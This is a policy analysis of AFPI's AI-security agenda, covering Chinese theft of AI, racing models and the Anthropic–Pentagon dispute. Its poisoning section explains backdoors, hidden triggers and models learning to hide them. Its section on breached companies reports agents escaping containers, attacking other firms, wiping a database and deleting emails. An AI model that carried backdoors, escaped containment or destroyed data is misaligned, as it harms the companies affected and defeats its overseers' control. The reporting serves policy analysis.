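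Mahmood's treatment of Chinese researchers is harder to defend. He cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and infers that most of them are Chinese nationals. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to help state intelligence, which Mahmood says leaves these researchers "little choice but to comply". His concern has a real basis. Chinese agents pressure citizens abroad, according to the investigation he cites, and a researcher with family in China may find it hard to refuse.

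Still, a first degree shows where someone studied at about the age of 20. It doesn't show their citizenship today, whether they have access to secrets, or whether they would hand them over. Nor does a law demanding cooperation show that people comply with it. Mahmood cites one conviction in AI, while the population in question makes up more than a third of the field's top researchers. He also quotes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that a Chinese lab could recruit *anyone* who knows the secrets for $100 million, which is an argument for limiting every employee's access, regardless of nationality.

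Treating these researchers as suspects could also help China. Lohn recommends attracting and keeping foreign talent, and says that American policies that drove such people away have helped Beijing's recruiters. Mahmood himself reports that China made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports, which suggests that Beijing would see their departure as a loss. To his credit, he does not recommend excluding people by nationality.

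Mahmood's claim about Iran goes furthest beyond his evidence. He told the committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems "powered by Chinese AI technology". In the brief, he describes this as Chinese AI "made with stolen U.S. technology". Both times, he cites a Washington Post article, "Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces", which describes companies selling intelligence, not weapons. Later in the testimony, he refers more carefully to Chinese satellite intelligence that Iran was reportedly using to find American targets.

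In AFPI's favour, good targeting information can matter as much as the missile, and a Chinese company could have used a distilled model to analyse the images. But Mahmood gives no evidence that one did. The claim about weapons overstates the reporting, and the added claim about stolen technology has no visible support.

### Sabotage by model poisoning

Model poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. An attacker might plant a backdoor, so that the model seems normal until a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. Developers collect much of their data from the open internet, which gives outsiders many chances to tamper with it.

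Mahmood's main technical evidence is an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers found that larger models did not require more malicious documents, even though those documents made up a smaller share of their training data.

Mahmood concludes that a few hundred documents could probably compromise even the largest models. That may be true, but the experiment did not test models nearly that large. Z.AI designed its delayed flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the models in the experiment. Mahmood also worries about "secret loyalties", which would make a model serve an attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger, though he says researchers have only theorised about these.

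Mahmood gives an example of poisoning that worked outside the laboratory, but the poisoned model was Chinese. In 2025 a lone Western researcher altered text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and the researcher could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Mahmood reasons that if one person could do this to China's best model at almost no cost, a well-funded intelligence service with people inside American companies could do much more damage. Lohn says leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy Anthropic's product.

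This is a good reason to prepare, especially since backdoors are hard to detect and attempts to remove them can train a model to hide them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has already said that concern about poisoning obstructs some uses of AI there. But Mahmood says the available evidence suggests that Chinese operatives will succeed. His evidence shows that such attacks are feasible, and he cites no attempt by China to poison an American model.

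### Steps toward nationalisation

Mahmood's last topic is a possible government takeover of China's AI industry, which is an odd fit for a list of ways to steal AI because it need not involve taking anything from others. He notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. He worries that state control would bring Chinese developers and hackers together, so that researchers could "shop" for the American secrets they needed.

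The evidence so far is modest. He cites power subsidies, computing vouchers, a planned national network to link public and private data centres, and the DeepSeek passports. These show that the government is increasingly involved in AI, but they are far from a single national project.

He argues that pooling would help because China's compute, which Epoch estimates at a fifth of Google's, is scattered. If Google had 100 units, China would have 20, and ten Chinese developers sharing those equally would have two each. Pooling would give one project all 20, ten times what any developer had before, but China's total would still be a fifth of Google's.

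Pooling therefore only allows China to run a larger single project. This could still matter, because Google spreads its chips across products, experiments and many models. If Google devoted 20 units to training one model, China could match it by pooling all its chips. But every other Chinese developer and business would then have to do without, which would undercut the government's aim of spreading AI through the economy. Mahmood's statement to Congress that centralisation "would bridge the gap" is too strong. He is right to say in the brief that China could compete more effectively.

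Epoch's estimate covers only chips that Chinese organisations own, so it excludes computing power they rent abroad. The ratio could also change. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, and that Chinese chipmakers hope to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one or two years. American companies are expanding quickly too, so more Chinese chips will not necessarily mean a larger Chinese share.

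### What AFPI wants done

Mahmood says AFPI does not support specific legislation because of its tax status as a charity, so he presents his proposals as options for Congress. This may also explain AFPI's silence on the chip bills.

The government has moved fastest on distillation. Mahmood proposed a task force, led by the NSA's AI Security Center, to develop defences and share intelligence with companies. One week later, on April 23, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences. He was more measured than AFPI about the results. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage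 to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of American models.

In the September advisory, the agencies did much of what AFPI wanted its task force to do. They told companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copyists.

In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would create a public list of those responsible for distillation attacks and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Members introduced it on April 15, the day before Mahmood testified, so AFPI can't claim to have started this effort (The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough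 to deter model theft.

It is less clear how far AFPI's other proposals have advanced since April. Mahmood wants the Pentagon to set minimum security standards for all large AI developers. The annual defence law for 2026 had already required the Pentagon to draw up a security framework, but set no deadline and covered only military contractors. The Pentagon had not published the framework by April. Mahmood makes a sound argument for going further. A company that loses its model to China bears only part of the damage to national security, so it will tend to spend too little on protection. Lohn also favours mandatory standards, and suggests limiting them to companies large enough to afford them.

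AFPI wants the NSA to test these defences by simulating attacks on AI companies that volunteer. It would also protect employees from retaliation when they report security weaknesses. Mahmood says some security researchers feel discouraged from telling policymakers about serious flaws, and that restrictive nondisclosure agreements keep others quiet. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

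The proposal to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year is in the testimony but not among the brief's recommendations. The lower figure is more than the office had received in total since 2023, and its British counterpart has received 11 times as much as CAISI. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, AFPI counted at least 21 tasks that two government documents had assigned to CAISI, which is a lot for such a small staff. AFPI wants the office to test frontier models, set technical standards and give other agencies expert help. Mahmood also asks Congress to authorise and fund the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which would study how adversaries use AI.

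Finally, Mahmood asks for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment by the US intelligence agencies, on Chinese AI. He wants it to establish how far the Chinese state supports the theft, how much each kind of theft has improved Chinese models, and what China's leaders intend. These questions are sensible but awkward for AFPI, because elsewhere in the brief Mahmood describes a coordinated campaign that the party's security services helped to create. On distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI said only that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

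## How do AFPI's positions compare with safety arguments against racing?

AFPI wants the United States to win the AI race, but many people who work on AI safety think the race itself is dangerous. They argue that competition pushes developers to cut precautions, which raises the risk of disaster for everyone, including the winner. Even a developer that understands the risk can end up cutting precautions, because a rival that cuts more will finish first.

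### How racing raises the risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, every team suffers a disaster.

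How much risk a team will take depends on its enmity towards its rival. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If the rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team leads a Chinese team by 0.2, both know it, and enmity is 0.8. If the Americans choose a safety level of 0.5, the Chinese team can accept defeat, which is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 to it, or cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, which is worth almost 0.3. It will therefore cut, and the Americans must cut too. The Chinese team stops gaining from further cuts only when American safety has fallen to 0.25, because winning would then be worth no more to it than the 0.05 it gets from losing. The Americans win at that safety level, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

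In general, the leader's safety level in this two-team race equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the race becomes safer if the teams become less hostile or the leader gets further ahead. Safety advocates usually emphasise reducing hostility, while AFPI's programme aims for a longer lead. AFPI's language may undermine the safety benefit of that lead, since officials who believe that losing to China would be nearly as bad as a disaster will accept a lot of risk to avoid losing.

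Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This counts against the proposal in the America First Policy Institute's Agenda for a "crash program" to track AI projects in adversary nations. But the teams in the model cannot negotiate as governments can, and governments would need information about each other to check that an agreement was working.

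In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They start from the belief that would justify a race: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. A system that powerful might also escape its makers' control, or give the few people who controlled it enough power to undermine democracy.

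Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to. Credible reassurance could therefore stop the race in a trust dilemma, but it wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

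Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, brought a version of this view to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, ten months before Mahmood testified there. Beall described two races. He wanted America to win the commercial and military race through deregulation, rapid adoption and better protection of its technology. But he said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing that might lead to a treaty if verification proved possible. Beall agrees with much of AFPI's programme, so someone can be tough on China without supporting a race to superintelligence.

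### The case for staying ahead

The best reply on AFPI's side is that China may not slow down even if America does. American restraint would then not prevent a dangerous system and might only change who builds it. Restraint would also shrink America's lead, and a country needs a large lead to be able to stop and test its most dangerous systems. In the model, a smaller lead makes the rest of the race more dangerous. With enmity at 0.8, halving the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

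Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offers a reason to build that lead early. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he argued that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." If he is right, a small advantage now could give the leader much more time later. But every delay would also set the leader back further, so it might never feel able to use that time.

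AFPI does not explain when America should use its lead to be more cautious, and that lead may be short. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that open-weight systems catch up with the frontier in three months on average, and that neither developers nor the government can limit their spread. This leaves little time for caution. It is also in tension with AFPI's support for open-weight models, since American open models would help rivals catch up too.

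AFPI's position makes most sense if China would keep racing or cheat on an agreement, if inspectors could not catch the cheating, and if American developers could learn to control advanced AI in the time their lead gives them. The case for a treaty depends on China's leaders fearing a loss of control over AI enough to accept limits, and on a reliable way to check compliance. It also assumes that AI is so hard to control that even a careful winner of the race would probably fail to do so.

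The evidence is mixed on whether Beijing would accept limits on superintelligence. Chan describes a government mainly interested in spreading useful AI, which suggests it might, but some Chinese programmes openly pursue human-level AI. Verifying such limits looks more feasible for huge data centres than for small projects, and Mahmood warns that some dangerous capabilities may need little compute. AFPI is less complacent about control of AI than its slogans suggest. In the same paper, Mahmood rejects "doomerism" but warns that as AI agents take on higher-stakes work, the potential for large-scale malfunction grows in ways that are hard to predict.

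### Where AFPI and safety advocates agree

Both sides want to restrict China's access to compute. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which builds advanced AI and warns about its dangers. Six days before Trump approved the sale of H200-class chips to China, he urged the government to block such sales and to close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the case for a longer lead does not depend on its motives.

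AFPI has moved closer to this position since publishing its Agenda, which asked only for a ban on chipmaking equipment. In May 2026 Mahmood called for stronger export rules and enforcement on chips and cloud computing as well. He did not mention the H200 or any bill, but he wrote that America should not supply advanced AI or its ingredients to those who seek to harm Americans, "whether sold willingly or stolen". That is hard to reconcile with selling large numbers of H200s to China.

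Both sides care about security at AI companies for the same reason. Mahmood says no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models, and that a thief could easily remove the models' safeguards. In the racing model, such a theft would eliminate the lead and the time it allows for caution.

AFPI supports whistleblowers who report security weaknesses, but safety advocates want broader support. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns about a wider range of risks, including loss of control.

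Mahmood also wants government agencies to test frontier models independently. The America First Policy Institute's Agenda, though, gives CAISI the job of measuring capabilities and issuing voluntary guidance, with no power to block a release. If tests found a serious danger, the government would need some other legal power to act.

The Agenda calls for research on AI that reliably follows "commander intent." This overlaps with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Drones that misread a commander's orders, for example, have an alignment problem. Solving that problem would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it wouldn't prevent a commander with bad intentions from misusing it.

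### Pauses, bans and talks with China

The two sides disagree over measures that would slow American developers. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on new large data centres. An AFPI op-ed, included in the institute's *Safeguarding the Homeland*, opened with "The state of New York wants to cede the AI race to China." AFPI's objection would apply more strongly to a national pause, which would give up far more computing power than a pause in one state.

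In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the much more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Congress has not passed it. The bill would remove American companies' incentive to cut precautions to reach superintelligence first. But American law cannot stop Chinese developers, which is why Beall wanted a treaty.

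Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their reply, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate fits the racing argument well, because one careful company cannot slow a race that others continue. It also suggests that a short delay by one developer would reduce America's lead only slightly.

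AFPI is more open to diplomacy than to pauses. Its Agenda recommends bilateral engagements with China to ensure that Beijing is not using dangerous or disruptive AI against Americans. In May, Mahmood went further and proposed making foreign adversaries prove this through technical verification. He therefore accepts that one country can check what another does with AI, which is the idea a treaty would depend on most.

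Mahmood's version is one-sided, however. China would be unlikely to let Americans inspect its data centres unless it could inspect American ones, and a deal giving both countries that right would look a lot like the treaty Beall suggested. Mahmood also wants tools to "potentially disable" foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities. That threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that America was preparing the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

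In September, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase commits either government to much, but the talks are close to what AFPI asked for in its Agenda and would be a necessary first step towards what Beall wants.

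### AI agents that broke into other companies

The question of control became much less theoretical in 2026. The America First Policy Institute's September 11 research report, *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, said that experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their developers' containers between April and August and then attacked the infrastructure of at least ten other companies. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) had reported in August that all three developers disclosed such hacks.

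AFPI treats these attacks as something to prevent, and its earlier paper from May, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, suggests how. It recommends security standards for frontier developers and for businesses that deploy agents, along with research on reliability. It cites reports of agents wiping a company's database and deleting the emails of an alignment director at Meta. As the title indicates, AFPI wants safer agents partly so that Americans will use more of them.

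CNAS (2026) called the first of the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a "warning shot". Its recommendations overlap with AFPI's on government testing, but it puts more weight on alignment science and on risks inside the companies. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, who warned that companies feel less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. Security standards might contain a misbehaving agent, but they would not help explain why it misbehaved, and a more capable agent might defeat them.

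Four days after AFPI's report, Faulkender issued a statement on protecting American leadership while addressing "legitimate national-security risks through existing authorities". AFPI did not say in its announcement which proposal or event he was answering. The position fits AFPI's general dislike of new regulation, and existing powers can be strong. In June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Brennan Center. Trump also issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum that month. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes them as a turn towards caution.

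But Congress wrote export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, and the summer's attacks began inside American companies. Existing legal authorities can also expire. In November, when Trump's AI task force discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, the law behind sharing such information was due to expire in December, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

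### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AFPI has gone furthest in opposing a developer's own limits in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

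Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

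Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His reply is a small example of the racing argument, since a company that keeps a precaution can lose the customer to one that doesn't. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

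In April, AFPI filed a brief supporting the government in the Anthropic case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, arguing that private companies should not dictate the terms of war. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, said that a company that sells itself as indispensable to American defence cannot then decide when the country may use its technology. AFPI says no one else filed a brief supporting the government.

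AFPI has a good point about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know before a battle whether a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. He also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

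That argument is a clearer case for replacing Anthropic than for punishing it. It gives no reason for a defence contractor to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the "private veto" Thayer describes was weaker than it sounds. AFPI shares some of Anthropic's concerns. It warns in its Agenda against using AI for mass surveillance, and by calling for research on commander intent, it concedes that reliability in military settings is an unsolved problem. The two disagree mainly over who should decide when a system is reliable enough.

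The government may now accept a limit similar to one of Anthropic's. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a preliminary decision on March 26 and again on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the law on supply chain risks. AFPI said the next day that she had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty a supplier can create. On September 3 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic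 was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation before it, and on September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. AFPI makes a similar argument. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged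 on November 20 that the full court would probably do so, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
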